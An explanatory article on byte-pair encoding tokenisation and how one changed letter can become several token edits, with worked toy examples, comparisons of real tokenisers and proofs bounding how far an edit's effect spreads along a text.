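# Byte-pair encoding and the measurement of small changes: how subword segmentation affects edit distance and robustness results

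## What is byte-pair encoding, and how is edit distance computed on its output?

Byte-pair encoding splits text into tokens, the units that a language model processes instead of letters or words. A token may be a whole word, a fragment such as *est*, or a single character. Byte-pair encoding builds its set of tokens by counting how often characters, and later longer pieces, appear next to each other in a large body of text. Most large language models use it or a close variant.

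Edit distance, a standard measure of how far apart two texts are, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. These edits can be counted in characters or in tokens. A typo that changes one character can replace several of the tokens the model receives. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, compared five families of tokenisers and found that substituting one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting an entire word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. The typo was therefore the larger change in tokens, although deleting a word usually changes more characters. Anyone who tests how a model copes with small changes to its input therefore has to say which unit they are counting.

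### From compression to word segmentation

Byte-pair encoding began as a way to compress files. *A New Algorithm for Data Compression* (Gage, 1994) describes a loop that finds the most frequent pair of adjacent bytes, replaces every occurrence with a byte value not found in the data, and repeats the process on the shortened data. The loop ends when no frequent pair remains or no unused byte values are left. The compressed file begins with a table of the replacements so that another program can undo them.

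Gage's example is the string ABABCABCD. The most frequent pair is AB, and replacing it with X gives XXCXCD. Replacing XC with Y then gives XYYD, which is four bytes instead of nine. Y stands for a pair that already contains X, and Gage considered this nesting the algorithm's real strength. It allows ten replacements to reduce a run of 1,024 identical bytes to a single byte. The name byte-pair encoding comes from Gage, but equivalent procedures had appeared earlier, in work on natural language in 1975 and on genetic sequences in 1984, as Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues (2021) record in their survey *Between words and characters*.

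Two decades later, neural machine translation systems typically worked with 30,000 to 50,000 words and had no good way to handle the rest, a serious limit in a language like German that forms new compounds freely. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, addressed this by running Gage's loop on words. They joined the two members of a frequent pair into a new symbol, so that *e* and *s* become *es*, rather than replacing the pair with a spare byte. The vocabulary can then grow without running out of byte values. They also marked the end of each word so that the original words could be restored afterwards, and they ignored pairs that cross a word boundary.

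Training also now stops after a fixed number of merges, called the merge budget, which the user sets beforehand. Each merge adds one token, so the vocabulary size is the number of distinct starting characters plus the merge budget. Sennrich and colleagues used 59,500 merges in one set-up and 89,500 in another, where the source and target languages shared one list of merges.

The merge budget determines how much text a token covers. With no merges, every token is a character, and with enough merges, every word in the training corpus becomes one token. The textbook chapter *Words and Tokens* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives vocabulary sizes of 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000, at which most English words are single tokens. Other languages get fewer tokens of their own when English dominates the training text. In one of the chapter's examples, a Spanish recipe sentence of 16 words takes 33 tokens,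 while its English translation of 14 words takes 18, punctuation included. There is no agreed way to choose the merge budget. Mielke and colleagues found contradictory advice in the literature and concluded that the best budget may depend on the task, the domain and the language.

### Training a tokeniser by hand

Sennrich and colleagues' sample code illustrates byte-pair encoding with a corpus that contains *low* 5 times, *lower* 2 times, *newest* 6 times and *widest* 3 times. Here, an underscore marks the end of each word, every word is first split into characters, and ties between equally frequent pairs go to the pair that comes first when the words are read in that order. The starting vocabulary has eleven symbols: ten letters and the underscore.

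The pair `e s` occurs nine times, once in each of the six occurrences of *newest* and the three of *widest*. The pairs `s t` and `t _` also occur nine times, but the algorithm merges `e s` because it comes first. It recounts the pairs after each merge.

| Merge | Most frequent pairs before the merge | New token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `e s` 9, `s t` 9, `t _` 9, `w e` 8, `l o` 7, `o w` 7 | `es` |
| 2 | `es t` 9, `t _` 9, `l o` 7, `o w` 7 | `est` |
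| 3 | `est _` 9, `l o` 7, `o w` 7 | `est_` |
| 4 | `l o` 7, `o w` 7, `n e` 6, `e w` 6, `w est_` 6 | `lo` |
| 5 | `lo w` 7, `n e` 6, `e w` 6, `w est_` 6 | `low` |

The pair `w e` shows how an early merge affects later ones. Its initial count is eight, higher than that of `l o`, but six of those occurrences are in *newest*, where the first merge joins the *e* to the *s*. That merge reduces the count of `w e` to two, and the pair never becomes a token.

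The next three merges produce `ne`, `new` and `newest_`, each from a pair with a count of six. The last four produce `low_`, from a pair with a count of five, and `wi`, `wid` and `widest_`, from pairs with a count of three. Training ends there because the merge budget is twelve, and the vocabulary has 23 tokens. Three of the four words are now single tokens. The rarest, *lower*, remains in four pieces: `low`, `e`, `r` and `_`. Some tokens, such as `est_` and `wid`, no longer occur in the corpus because they have been merged into longer ones, but they stay in the vocabulary and can appear when new words are segmented.

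### Encoding new text

Training produces an ordered list of merge rules. To tokenise new text, a program splits it into characters and applies the rules in the order they were learned. Jurafsky and Martin point out that pair frequencies in the new text have no effect, since the rule order was already set by the frequencies in the training data.

The merge rules can segment words that are not in the toy corpus, such as *lowest*, which starts as `l o w e s t _`. The first three rules build `es`, `est` and `est_` at its end, the fourth and fifth build `lo` and `low` at its start, and the other seven do not apply. The result is two tokens, `low est_`.

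The same vocabulary could spell that word in other ways, such as `lo w est_`. *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) lists five token sequences for "Hello World" under one vocabulary, including `_Hell/o/_world` and `_H/ello/_world`, where the underscore stands for a space. A translation model treats these as completely different inputs. Kudo used this ambiguity by training on randomly sampled segmentations. Byte-pair encoding produces exactly one sequence for each text, called its canonical segmentation.

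Every text has a single outcome because each step allows only one merge. In *Formalizing BPE Tokenization*, Berglund and van der Merwe (2023) define a step as applying the highest-ranked rule that matches anywhere in the current sequence, at the leftmost place where it matches. The process stops when no rule matches. In their example, the rules are a+b, a+bc, b+c and ab+c, in that order, and the string `abcbcab` becomes `abc bc ab`. The second rule never applies, despite its high rank, because by the time a `bc` exists, the first rule has already joined the *a* to the *b*.

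Some programs depart from this definition by applying one rule to all its occurrences before they look at the priorities again. This can change the output. In *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding*, Nidhögg (2026) gives five hand-made rules that turn `aabaab` into `aabaa b` under one method and `aab aab` under the other. The two methods agree whenever every rule that makes a token comes before every rule that uses it, and tokenising then amounts to one left-to-right pass per rule. Nidhögg checked that the merge list of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, meets this condition, so for practical purposes the canonical segmentation is well defined.

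Before merging, most tokenisers split the text into pre-tokens, chunks that merges may not cross. A pattern typically splits the text at spaces and punctuation and breaks long numbers into groups of three digits. In most current systems, each word keeps the space in front of it, which replaces the older end-of-word mark. Spaces and capitals can therefore change how a word is split. Jurafsky and Martin note that the tokeniser of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, has one token for *anyhow* after a space but splits a sentence-initial *Anyhow* into `Any` and `how`.

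Pre-tokens usually confine each merge to about one word. They can be longer in Thai, Chinese and Japanese, which put no spaces between words, and in compressed program code, which often omits spaces. A variant called SuperBPE deliberately removes this limit in a second stage of training, so a single token can span several words.

Many tokenisers, including GPT-2's, start from bytes instead of characters. UTF-8, the standard way to store text, uses one byte for an English letter, two for *ñ*, three for most Chinese characters and four for many emoji. A byte has only 256 possible values, so a tokeniser that starts with all of them can represent any text. But edit distance in bytes then has to be distinguished from edit distance in characters or tokens. Changing *n* to *ñ* is one edit in characters but two in bytes, a substitution and an insertion.

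WordPiece and unigram segmentation are two common methods related to byte-pair encoding. WordPiece merges the pair that most improves a simple language model's fit to the corpus, rather than the most frequent pair, and encodes each word by repeatedly taking the longest token that matches. Unigram segmentation starts with a large vocabulary, prunes it to the target size, and then chooses the most probable way to split each text.

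### Levenshtein distance and its unit

The edit distance in general use is the one that the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced in 1965, in which an insertion, a deletion and a substitution each cost 1. It applies to sequences of any kind of symbol. Let X and Y be two sequences, and let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i symbols of X and the first j symbols of Y. Turning i symbols into nothing takes i deletions, so D(i, 0) = i, and in the same way D(0, j) = j. Every other value is the smallest of three sums, each built on a neighbouring cell of the table:

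- D(i−1, j) + 1, which deletes the i-th symbol of X;
- D(i, j−1) + 1, which inserts the j-th symbol of Y;
- D(i−1, j−1) + c, which pairs the two symbols up, with c = 0 if they are equal and c = 1 if they differ.

Filling in the table row by row gives the distance between the full sequences in the last cell. For *low* and *owl*, with *low* down the side:

| | start | o | w | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
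| **start** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **l** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **o** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **w** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The last cell is the smallest of 3 + 1 from above, 1 + 1 from the left and 2 + 1 from the diagonal, which is 2. The two edits are deleting the *l* at the front and inserting an *l* at the end. Comparing the words letter by letter, without shifting one against the other, would give three mismatches.

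Some authors count a substitution as 2 because it is equivalent to a deletion plus an insertion. Jurafsky and Martin compute the distance between *intention* and *execution* both ways, and get 5 when a substitution counts as 1 and 8 when it counts as 2. A distance therefore means little unless the reader knows how each edit was counted. The definitions below all count each edit as 1.

Character distance applies the recurrence to characters, word distance to words, and token distance to the canonical segmentations of the two texts. Nidhögg defines token distance this way but calls it label distance. Two tokens are treated as either identical or different, regardless of how many letters they share. For example, `newest_` and `new` share three letters, but replacing one with the other counts as a full edit, just as replacing either with `wid` does.

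Edit distance depends on the unit counted, as a sentence from Berglund and van der Merwe shows. Under GPT-2's vocabulary, ignoring its treatment of spaces as they do, each word of "taking a ride on a boat" is one token, while *vessel* is two, `ves` and `sel`. Replacing *boat* with *vessel* takes one edit in words (a substitution), two in tokens (a substitution and an insertion), and six in characters, since the two words have no letter in common.

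Raw counts grow with the length of the text, so researchers often divide them by the length of the clean text, the version before the change. Tao and colleagues divide the Levenshtein distance between the two token sequences by the number of tokens in the clean one. The same division works in any unit, as long as the distance and the length are measured in the same one.

| Unit | Edits | Length of the clean sentence | Normalised distance |
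|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 6 | 23 | 0.26 |
| Word | 1 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Token | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |

A normalised distance does not behave like a percentage, because it can exceed 1 and it depends on which text is treated as the clean one. If a clean text of one token turns into three different tokens, the distance is 3. If the sentence with *vessel* is the clean one, it has seven tokens, and the same two edits give 0.29 instead of 0.33.

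## Why can one changed letter count as several token edits?

A merge rule applies only when both of its parts are present, so a typo that removes a letter can stop an early rule from applying. Every later rule that depends on its result also fails, and the word stays split into tokens that mostly differ from those of the correct spelling. The number of token edits that one character edit causes is called its amplification, after the "token-level amplification" that Tao and colleagues describe.

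### How a typo breaks up a word

The toy tokeniser trained on *low*, *lower*, *newest* and *widest* uses six of its twelve merge rules to build *newest*. A typist who leaves out the second *e* writes *newst*, which is at a character distance of 1 from *newest*. The table shows what each of those six rules does to both spellings.

| Rule | *newest* | *newst* |
|---|---|---|
| start | `n e w e s t _` | `n e w s t _` |
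| 1: `e` + `s` | `n e w es t _` | fails, no *e* before the *s* |
| 2: `es` + `t` | `n e w est _` | fails, no `es` |
| 3: `est` + `_` | `n e w est_` | fails, no `est` |
| 6: `n` + `e` | `ne w est_` | `ne w s t _` |
| 7: `ne` + `w` | `new est_` | `new s t _` |
| 8: `new` + `est_` | `newest_` | fails, no `est_` |

The typo directly disables only the first rule. The second, third and eighth rules fail because each needs a token that the previous rule in the chain would have made. The *s*, *t* and end mark are still in the word, but this tokeniser has no rule that joins them without the *e*. The typo becomes four tokens, none of which matches the correct word's single token, so the token distance is 4 (one substitution and three insertions).

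Deleting the whole word *newest* from a sentence would count as only one token edit, because the words on either side are separate pre-tokens and keep their own segmentation. This asymmetry between deleting a word and changing a letter is behind the averages that Tao and colleagues measured on real tokenisers. Pre-tokens also usually confine a typo's effect to one word, and Nidhögg proves when an edit's effect stays bounded without them.

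The token distance depends on which letter is missing. Leaving out the *w* gives `ne est_`, a distance of only 2, because the merges that build `est_` still apply. Leaving out the *n*, the first *e* or the *t* gives a distance of 3, and leaving out the second *e* or the *s* gives 4. The average over the six letters is about 3.2.

The token distance also depends on how ties are broken in training. The first merge, `e s`, was tied with `s t`. If the algorithm had merged `s t` first, then `st _`, and only then added the *e*, the typo would have been split into `new st_`, at a distance of 2. Two tokenisers trained on the same words with the same number of merges can therefore give distances for the same typo that differ by a factor of two.

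Real tokenisers also differ in how many token edits they produce for one changed letter. *TokSuite* (2025), which compares fourteen language models that share an architecture but use different tokenisers, includes the Turkish word *saatteki* ("in the hour") and its one-letter misspelling *saatdeki*. The tokeniser of the multilingual model BLOOM splits the correct form into `sa atte ki` and the misspelling into `saat de ki`, which is two token edits. Changing the fifth letter also changes the first token, because the *t* before it can now join the letters on its left to form `saat`. The misspelling's split is more sensible, since *saat* is the Turkish word for "hour". For the same error, XGLM's tokeniser changes one token (`saat teki` to `saat deki`), and TokenMonster's changes three.

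### What the merge budget does to the count

Stopping the toy training early shows how the distance from *newest* to *newst* grows with the number of merges.

| Merges | *newest* | *newst* | Token distance | Divided by clean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `n e w e s t _` | `n e w s t _` | 1 | 1/7 |
| 1 | `n e w es t _` | `n e w s t _` | 1 | 1/6 |
| 2 | `n e w est _` | `n e w s t _` | 2 | 2/5 |
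| 3 | `n e w est_` | `n e w s t _` | 3 | 3/4 |
| 7 | `new est_` | `new s t _` | 3 | 3/2 |
| 8 or more | `newest_` | `new s t _` | 4 | 4 |

The normalised distance rises much faster than the raw one. Between no merges and eight, the number of edits goes from 1 to 4 while the clean word shrinks from seven tokens to one, so the normalised distance increases 28-fold. Between the third merge and the seventh, the number of edits stays the same, but the normalised distance doubles because two more merges have shortened the clean word.

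The table also shows how a distance normalised by the length of the clean text can exceed 1. The Levenshtein distance between two sequences is never greater than the length of the longer one. Deleting or substituting a character cannot make a text longer in characters, so the normalised character distance is at most 1. But the same edits can increase the number of tokens. *newst* has one letter fewer than *newest* but three more tokens, so the token distance can exceed the clean text's length in tokens.

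When the edits turn one word into another, the token distance can rise and then fall as BPE adds merges. This happens with *newest* and *widest*, which are three character edits apart.

| Merges | *newest* to *newst* | *newest* to *widest* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 11 | 4 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 1 |

From the tenth merge on, *widest* is fewer token edits from *newest* than the typo *newst* is, although it is three times as far in character edits. The last three merges combine *widest* into a single token, so one substitution now turns either word into the other. A test that allowed only one token edit per word would admit *widest*, which changes the meaning, and exclude *newst*, which most readers would barely notice.

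### When a larger merge budget shrinks the distance

*Widest* came closer because it became a single token, and a misspelling can do the same if it is common enough in the training corpus. Suppose the toy corpus also contains *newst* four times. The pairs `s t` and `t _` now occur thirteen times each, while `e s` still occurs nine times. The tokeniser therefore builds `st_` first and adds the *e* later, so *newest* and *newst* share more pieces. Their token distance is 1 for the first seven merges. It rises to 2 at the eighth, when *newest* becomes one token and *newst* is still `new st_`. At the tenth merge *newst* becomes one token too, and the distance returns to 1.

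The misspelling can change the segmentation without becoming a token itself. If *newst* occurs just once in the corpus, it breaks the tie in favour of `s t`, and after twelve merges the typo is segmented as `new st_`, at a distance of 2 instead of 4. The toy corpus has only sixteen other words, so adding one has far more influence than it would in a real corpus.

*Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025) discusses the same dependence in full-sized tokenisers. In its example, *doing* might be a single token while the informal spelling *doin* becomes `do` and `in`. Dropping one letter then counts as two token edits, but it would count as one if *doin* had its own token. Whether it does depends on the merge budget and the corpus. A spelling that never occurs in the corpus cannot become a token at any budget, and a rare one needs a large budget. Wegmann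 and colleagues trained tokenisers on samples of about 1.5 billion words each, including biomedical abstracts and tweets, and expected the abstracts to contain less spelling variation. With the same budget, a tokeniser trained on tweets should therefore keep more informal spellings whole.

Raising the merge budget has two opposing effects on the number of token edits a typo causes. It merges the correct word into fewer tokens, which leaves fewer for the two spellings to share, and it may eventually do the same to the misspelling. The first effect usually comes earlier because most misspellings are much rarer than the words they replace, and the second never comes if the typo is absent from the corpus. These counts don't measure how vocabulary size affects the accuracy of trained models.

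### Why frequent words have the most to lose

Byte-pair encoding merges frequent words into single tokens first. If a typo in such a word changes the token sequence, the change takes at least one edit against a clean length of one, so the normalised distance is at least 1. A rarer word is already split into several tokens, and it can keep the ones the typo doesn't touch. In the finished toy tokeniser, *lower* is `low e r _`. Dropping its *e* gives `low r _`, which is one edit out of four tokens, while dropping the second *e* of *newest* takes four edits against a single token.

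*TokSuite* reports the same pattern in real tokenisers. Tokenisers that keep whole words as tokens tended to be more vulnerable to noise, while those that use smaller pieces segmented the clean and noisy versions more consistently. One of its examples is *doctor* mistyped as *doctro*, which counts as two character edits because Levenshtein distance has no operation for swapping letters. The table leaves out the marks for leading spaces and continued words.

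| Tokeniser | *doctor* | *doctro* | Token distance | Divided by clean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GPT-4o, Tekken, Aya | `doctor` | `doct ro` | 2 | 2 |
| mBERT | `doctor` | `doc tro` | 2 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2 | `doctor` | `do ct ro` | 3 | 3 |
| Comma | `do ctor` | `doc tro` | 2 | 1 |
| ByT5 (bytes) | `d o c t o r` | `d o c t r o` | 2 | 0.33 |

For most of these tokenisers, two character edits become two token edits, so the raw count shows no amplification. Only Llama-3.2's tokeniser turns them into three. The normalised distances still range from 0.33 to 3, mainly because the clean word is six tokens long in one case and one token long in most of the others. If a report gives only the normalised distance, readers can't tell whether a difference comes from the number of token edits or the length of the clean word.

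A typo often splits a word into tokens that were rare in the model's training data. In the toy corpus, twelve merges absorb every `new`, `s` and `t` into longer tokens. A model trained on that corpus would therefore have had no training examples of three of the four tokens in the typo *newst*. *BPE-Dropout* (2019) documents this absorption in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, where frequent character sequences rarely appeared as separate tokens in the segmented text.

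Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, call the extreme cases intermediate merge residues. These are tokens such as `includ` and `delet`, which the tokeniser created as steps towards *include* and *delete* but hardly ever uses in its final segmentation. To find them, Sun and colleagues ran six widely used tokenisers over a large sample of English web text. For each token, they compared how often it remained in the final segmentation with how often a later merge absorbed it. They also checked how varied its neighbours were, to avoid counting useful prefixes such as *re* as residues. By this test, residues made up between 4% (BLOOM) and 10% (Gemma-3) of the tokens written in plain Latin characters.

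Residues reappear in misspellings and other unusual text, and Sun and colleagues argue that models handle them badly because training examples are lacking. A forum discussion, *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens*, gives the example of `volunte`, a GPT-2 token that appears mainly in rare variants and misspellings such as *volunteeers*.

A model looks up a separate list of numbers, a vector, for each token, and the vectors for a word's pieces do not simply add up to the vector for the whole word, even when the pieces are familiar. In *Tokenization Falling Short*, Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared the vector for *assignment* with its decomposition into `assign` and `ment`. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was only 0.21. For *import* and its pieces `im` and `port`, it was 0.13. Token distance treats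 a token and its fragments as entirely different symbols, and these results suggest that this is less artificial than it may look, at least where text enters the model, though later layers can still combine the pieces.

### Capitals, doubled letters, spaces and look-alikes

A tokeniser treats *B* and *b* as being as different as *B* and *k*. *Char2Subword* (Aguilar, McCann and colleagues, 2020) shows that the multilingual model mBERT encodes *business* as one token but *BUSINESS* as four, `B US INE SS`. All eight characters have changed, so the character distance is 8, while the token distance is only 4. But when each distance is divided by the clean word's length in the same units, the result is 1 for characters and 4 for tokens.

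Capitalizing the first letter of a word often causes fewer token edits than other one-letter changes, because many vocabularies store both forms. mBERT has separate tokens for *business* and *Business*, so the change is one edit whether counted in characters or tokens. *The Languini Kitchen* (2023) counted 8,160 duplicates in a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, about a quarter of the total, once case, spaces and punctuation were ignored.

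An extra letter can change how a word is split even though every original letter is still there. *Helllo*, another example from Aguilar and colleagues, produces the piece *hell*. mBERT's WordPiece tokeniser looks for the longest match instead of applying merges, and the extra *l* ends that match at a different place. *TokSuite* gives *capitall*, an old spelling of *capital*. mBERT splits it into `capital` and `l`, which keeps the original token and counts as one edit. Most of the other tokenisers split it into `capit` and `all`, presumably because the rule that builds `all` comes before the one that would complete `capital`. Where *capital* is normally one token, this split counts as two edits.

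A missing space joins two pre-tokens into one. The tokeniser of Llama 3.1 has a single token for *pipeline* with its leading space, but it encodes *pipe* and *line* as two tokens when it receives them separately, according to *TokTier* (2026). Deleting the space in *pipe line* therefore replaces two tokens with one that matches neither, so one missing character counts as at least two token edits.

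A misplaced space can disrupt tokenisation more. *TokSuite* includes the Turkish phrase *gün sayısı* ("number of days") mistyped as *güns ayısı*. Moving the space takes two character edits. Llama-3.2's tokeniser encodes each correct word as one token but splits the mistyped phrase into four: `gü ns ay ısı`. None of the tokens match, so the token edit distance is 4 and the normalised distance is 2.

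Look-alike characters can change the tokens without changing what a reader sees. *TokSuite* tests English text in which the Cyrillic letter *о* replaces the Latin *o*. UTF-8 stores the Cyrillic letter as two bytes, both different from the Latin letter's single byte, and no merge rule learned from the Latin letter applies to it. If the toy vocabulary included the Cyrillic letter, *low* written with it would become four tokens instead of one.

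Digits that stand in for letters can split a word before merging starts. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, give the example of *cl0sed*, with a zero in place of the *o*. GPT-2's pre-tokeniser separates letters from digits, so it splits the word on each side of the zero. The word therefore takes at least three tokens, however many merges the tokeniser learns and however often people write it.

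Some tokenisers clean up the text first, which can remove an edit. XGLM's applies a standard Unicode conversion called NFKC, which turns the wide letters used in East Asian typesetting into ordinary ones, so writing *Python* in wide letters changes six characters but no tokens. NFKC does not turn Cyrillic letters into Latin ones, so the false *о* remains. The effect varies most for invisible zero-width characters. According to *TokSuite*, the tokenisers of mBERT and XGLM normalise or remove them, so inserting one may leave the tokens unchanged, while in ByT5, which works on raw bytes, it adds three tokens.

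## How far along a text can the effect of one edit spread?

In ordinary English prose, pre-tokens usually confine the effect of one changed letter to a single word. Without them, tokens to the left of the edit can change only within a fixed distance that depends on the merge list, but token boundaries to the right can move all the way to the end of the text, however long it is. For most trained tokenisers, though, the number of token edits has a limit even when every boundary moves.

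The effect of an edit ends at the first token boundary after it that both versions of the text share. Merging only removes boundaries, so no merge crossed a boundary that remains at the end. The program therefore merged the text to the right of that boundary as if it stood alone. Since this text is the same in both versions, its tokens are the same too.

### Adding text at the end and at the beginning

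Berglund and van der Merwe proved that appended text can change at most as many of the earlier tokens as there are merge rules, provided that each rule comes after any rules that create the tokens it merges. The program can then apply the rules one at a time, each across the whole text, and each rule extends the change at most one token further left. The first rule may join the last old token to the new text, the second may then affect the token before it, and so on.

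A chain of rules can reach this limit. Suppose the rules are c + d, b + cd and a + bcd. No rule applies to *abc*, so it stays as three tokens. Appending *d* makes all three rules apply in turn, which replaces those three tokens with the single token `abcd`.

The reach can be longer when measured in letters, because later rules can build long tokens. Nidhögg uses a list whose rules join a + a, aa + aa and aaaa + aaaa. Seven *a*'s become `aaaa aa a`, and adding an eighth joins all eight into one token. Each further doubling rule roughly doubles the reach, which is 2^m − 1 letters for m rules. Nidhögg proves that the reach of appended text is finite for every merge list, including lists where a rule that uses a token comes before the rule that makes it.

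The effect of text added at the front has no such general limit. In Berglund and van der Merwe's example, the rules c + ab, ab + c and a + b, in that order of priority, turn *abcabcabc* into `abc abc abc`. With one more *c* in front, the result is `cab cab cab c`. The first `ab` in the longer text forms between two unmerged *c*s. The rule c + ab has priority, so `ab` merges with the *c* on its left, which leaves the *c* on its right to merge with the next `ab`. With a thousand repetitions of *abc*, adding the one letter results in 1,001 token edits.

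This asymmetry arises because programs, by convention, merge the leftmost match first. If they merged the rightmost match first, the two sides would swap roles. An edit in the middle of a text acts as appended text for what comes before it and as prepended text for what comes after. Nidhögg proved that a merge list limits the token distance for one-letter edits anywhere in a text if and only if it limits the distance for single letters added at the front.

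### Moving every boundary at the cost of one token edit

Berglund and van der Merwe left open which merge lists allow unlimited change from the left, though their random tests suggested that the change was often finite. Nidhögg answered the question in November 2026 by separating two measures of the change caused by adding a letter at the front of a text. One is the origin ripple, which is the position in the original text of the last letter whose token now starts or ends in a different place, or zero if there is none. The other is the token distance between the segmentations before and after the addition.

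Token distance and origin ripple can differ greatly, as in a merge list with the single rule a + a. This list splits six *a*'s into `aa aa aa`, and adding one *a* in front gives `aa aa aa a`. The second sequence has one extra token, so the token distance is 1. But the boundaries inside the original six letters have moved from after the second and fourth letters to after the first, third and fifth. Each of the six letters is now in a token with a different span, so the origin ripple is 6. For a run of 600 *a*'s, the origin ripple would be 600 and the token distance would still be 1.

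Programs that store the position of each token, for example to match tokens with labelled words, would have to update every stored position. A model would receive the same tokens as before, plus one at the end. Nidhögg proved that the token distance is never more than the origin ripple plus one, so small boundary movements guarantee a small token distance. The rule a + a shows that the converse is false.

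In a list that meets the ordering condition, every rule that makes a token comes before every rule that uses it. Such a list allows unlimited boundary movement exactly when it has an effective self-pair, which is a rule that joins a token to a copy of itself, where two copies can still be next to each other when the program reaches the rule. A self-pair divides a run of copies into twos from the left, so one extra copy at the front changes every pair in the run. A rule that joins two different tokens can carry the disagreement at most one token further to the right.

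Some self-pairs have no effect because an earlier rule always breaks up the copies. In the list a + b, b + a, ba + ba, the first rule turns *baba* into `b ab a`, so two copies of `ba` are never side by side. With these rules, adding a letter at the front of a text moves boundaries in at most the original text's first two letters.

Nidhögg also checked 484 small lists, each with one to three rules and a two-letter alphabet. All of them met the ordering condition, which guarantees a limit on token distance. Boundary movement was unlimited in 370 of the lists and reached at most six letters in the other 114. This goes against the impression from Berglund and van der Merwe's random tests, though lists this small aren't a sample of real tokenisers.

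### A merge list with unlimited token distance

The 2023 version of Berglund and van der Merwe's theory required an earlier rule to make each longer token that a rule uses. It didn't forbid a later rule from making the same token again. Nidhögg gives a list of six rules that meets this requirement but breaks the ordering condition:

1. a + a
2. a + b
3. a + ab
4. b + aab
5. aab + b
6. aa + b

Rules 4 and 5 use the token `aab`, which can be made by rule 3 before them or by rule 6 after them. The table shows how the rules apply to the text *aabbaabb* and to the same text with a *b* in front. Rules 2 and 3 never apply to either text, because rule 1 has already joined all the *a*'s in pairs.

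| Step | *aabbaabb* | *baabbaabb* |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1, wherever it applies | `aa b b aa b b` | `b aa b b aa b b` |
| Rule 6 | `aab b aa b b` | `b aab b aa b b` |
| Rule 5 on the left, rule 4 on the right | `aabb aa b b` | `baab b aa b b` |
| Rule 6 | `aabb aab b` | `baab b aab b` |
| Rule 5 on the left, rule 4 on the right | `aabb aabb` | `baab baab b` |

In the original text, each new `aab` has a free *b* only on its right, so rule 5 applies. The added letter puts a free *b* on the left as well. Rule 4 has priority over rule 5, so the program joins the `aab` to the *b* on its left. That leaves the *b* on the right free when the program makes the next `aab`, so the pattern repeats through the whole text.

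The two segmentations share no tokens, and the token distance between them is 3. For n repetitions of *aabb* the distance is n + 1, so adding one letter to a 4,000-letter text of this kind produces a token distance of 1,001. The numbers of changed boundaries and changed tokens both grow without limit as the text gets longer.

The ordering condition rules this out because the program never has to go back to an earlier rule after applying a later one. Standard training can only join tokens that already exist, so it produces ordered lists such as GPT-2's. But the merge list published with Llama 3 doesn't meet the condition. Its second rule joins a space to a run of three spaces, a token that no rule makes until the fifteenth. The limits for ordered lists therefore don't apply directly to the published list, though token distance in Llama 3's tokeniser may still be limited.

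### How the limit grows with the number of rules

For an ordered list of m rules, Nidhögg proved that one inserted, deleted or substituted letter causes at most (m + 1)(m + 2)/2 token edits. With the single rule a + b, the limit is 3, and inserting a *c* in the middle of *ab* reaches it. The insertion turns the single token `ab` into `a c b`, which is one substitution and two insertions away.

With the two rules a + a and aa + aa, eleven *a*'s become `aaaa aaaa aa a`. Inserting a *b* after the third letter gives `aa a b aaaa aaaa`, which is a token distance of 5 from the original. The leftover pieces `aa` and `a` have moved from the end of the text to just before the *b*. Each further doubling rule can add one leftover piece at both positions, so m such rules give a distance of 2m + 1 on a suitable text.

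Nidhögg computed the largest token distance over ordered lists of rules on a two-letter alphabet and found 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 for one to five rules. The five-rule calculation covered 308,816 lists. These results fit 2m + 1, where m is the number of rules, but the pattern fails from six rules on. Nidhögg constructed larger lists in which one edit produces leftover pieces at several places along the text, with about one piece per level of doubling at each place. Both the number of places and the number of levels can grow with m, so the token distance grows as m squared.

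The proof of the upper limit compares the two token sequences after each rule, dividing them into stretches that match and clusters that differ. The size of a cluster is the length of its longer side. At the start there is one cluster, of size 1. If there are c clusters, the next rule can increase their total size by at most c + 1. Only a self-pair can create a new cluster, and it can create at most one. If every rule adds a cluster, the total size after m rules is at most (m + 1)(m + 2)/2, which is 3 after the first rule, 6 after the second and 10 after the third.

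For large m, the largest token distance over all ordered lists lies between about m²/10 and m²/2, but its exact size is still an open problem. This is the worst case over every possible list and text, so a particular tokeniser need not reach even the lower figure.

GPT-2's list has m = 50,000 rules, so the upper limit is about 1.25 billion token edits. This limit doesn't help with an ordinary paragraph, because two versions with about 200 tokens each can't be more than about 200 token edits apart. Nidhögg also gives a tighter formula that accounts for the number of self-pairs. GPT-2 has 244, which reduces the limit to about 12.3 million, still far too high to turn a guarantee about token edits into a useful one about characters.

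### Measurements on GPT-2's merge list

All 244 of GPT-2's self-pairs are effective. The first is the 42nd rule in the list, which joins *l* to *l*. Before that rule, adding a letter at the front moves boundaries only within the first three letters at most. From that rule on, there is no limit to how far along the text boundaries can move. Nidhögg found the same in cl100k_base and o200k_base, two later OpenAI merge tables with 305 and 513 effective self-pairs. In both, the first rule joins two spaces, so adding a space in front of a run of spaces changes the span of every token in the run.

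How far an added character can move token boundaries can depend on which character it is. Using only the first 800 merges of GPT-2's list, Nidhögg tested each of the 78 symbols that occur in them. Adding any of 30 symbols could move boundaries without limit, while adding any of the other 48 moved them at most nine positions into the text.

Nidhögg also measured the reach of appended text, meaning how far back it can change the tokens. For GPT-2's full list the reach is 129 bytes, so every token that ends at least 129 bytes before the end of the text read so far is final, whatever comes next. An earlier bound, which Nidhögg credits to Mamouras and colleagues, adds up the lengths of the left-hand parts of all the rules and gives 167,515. Berglund and van der Merwe had bounded a closely related quantity by multiplying the number of rules by the length of the longest token. That gives 6.4 million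 for GPT-2, while the exact value is 119.

The measured reach grows much more slowly with the merge budget than the bound does.

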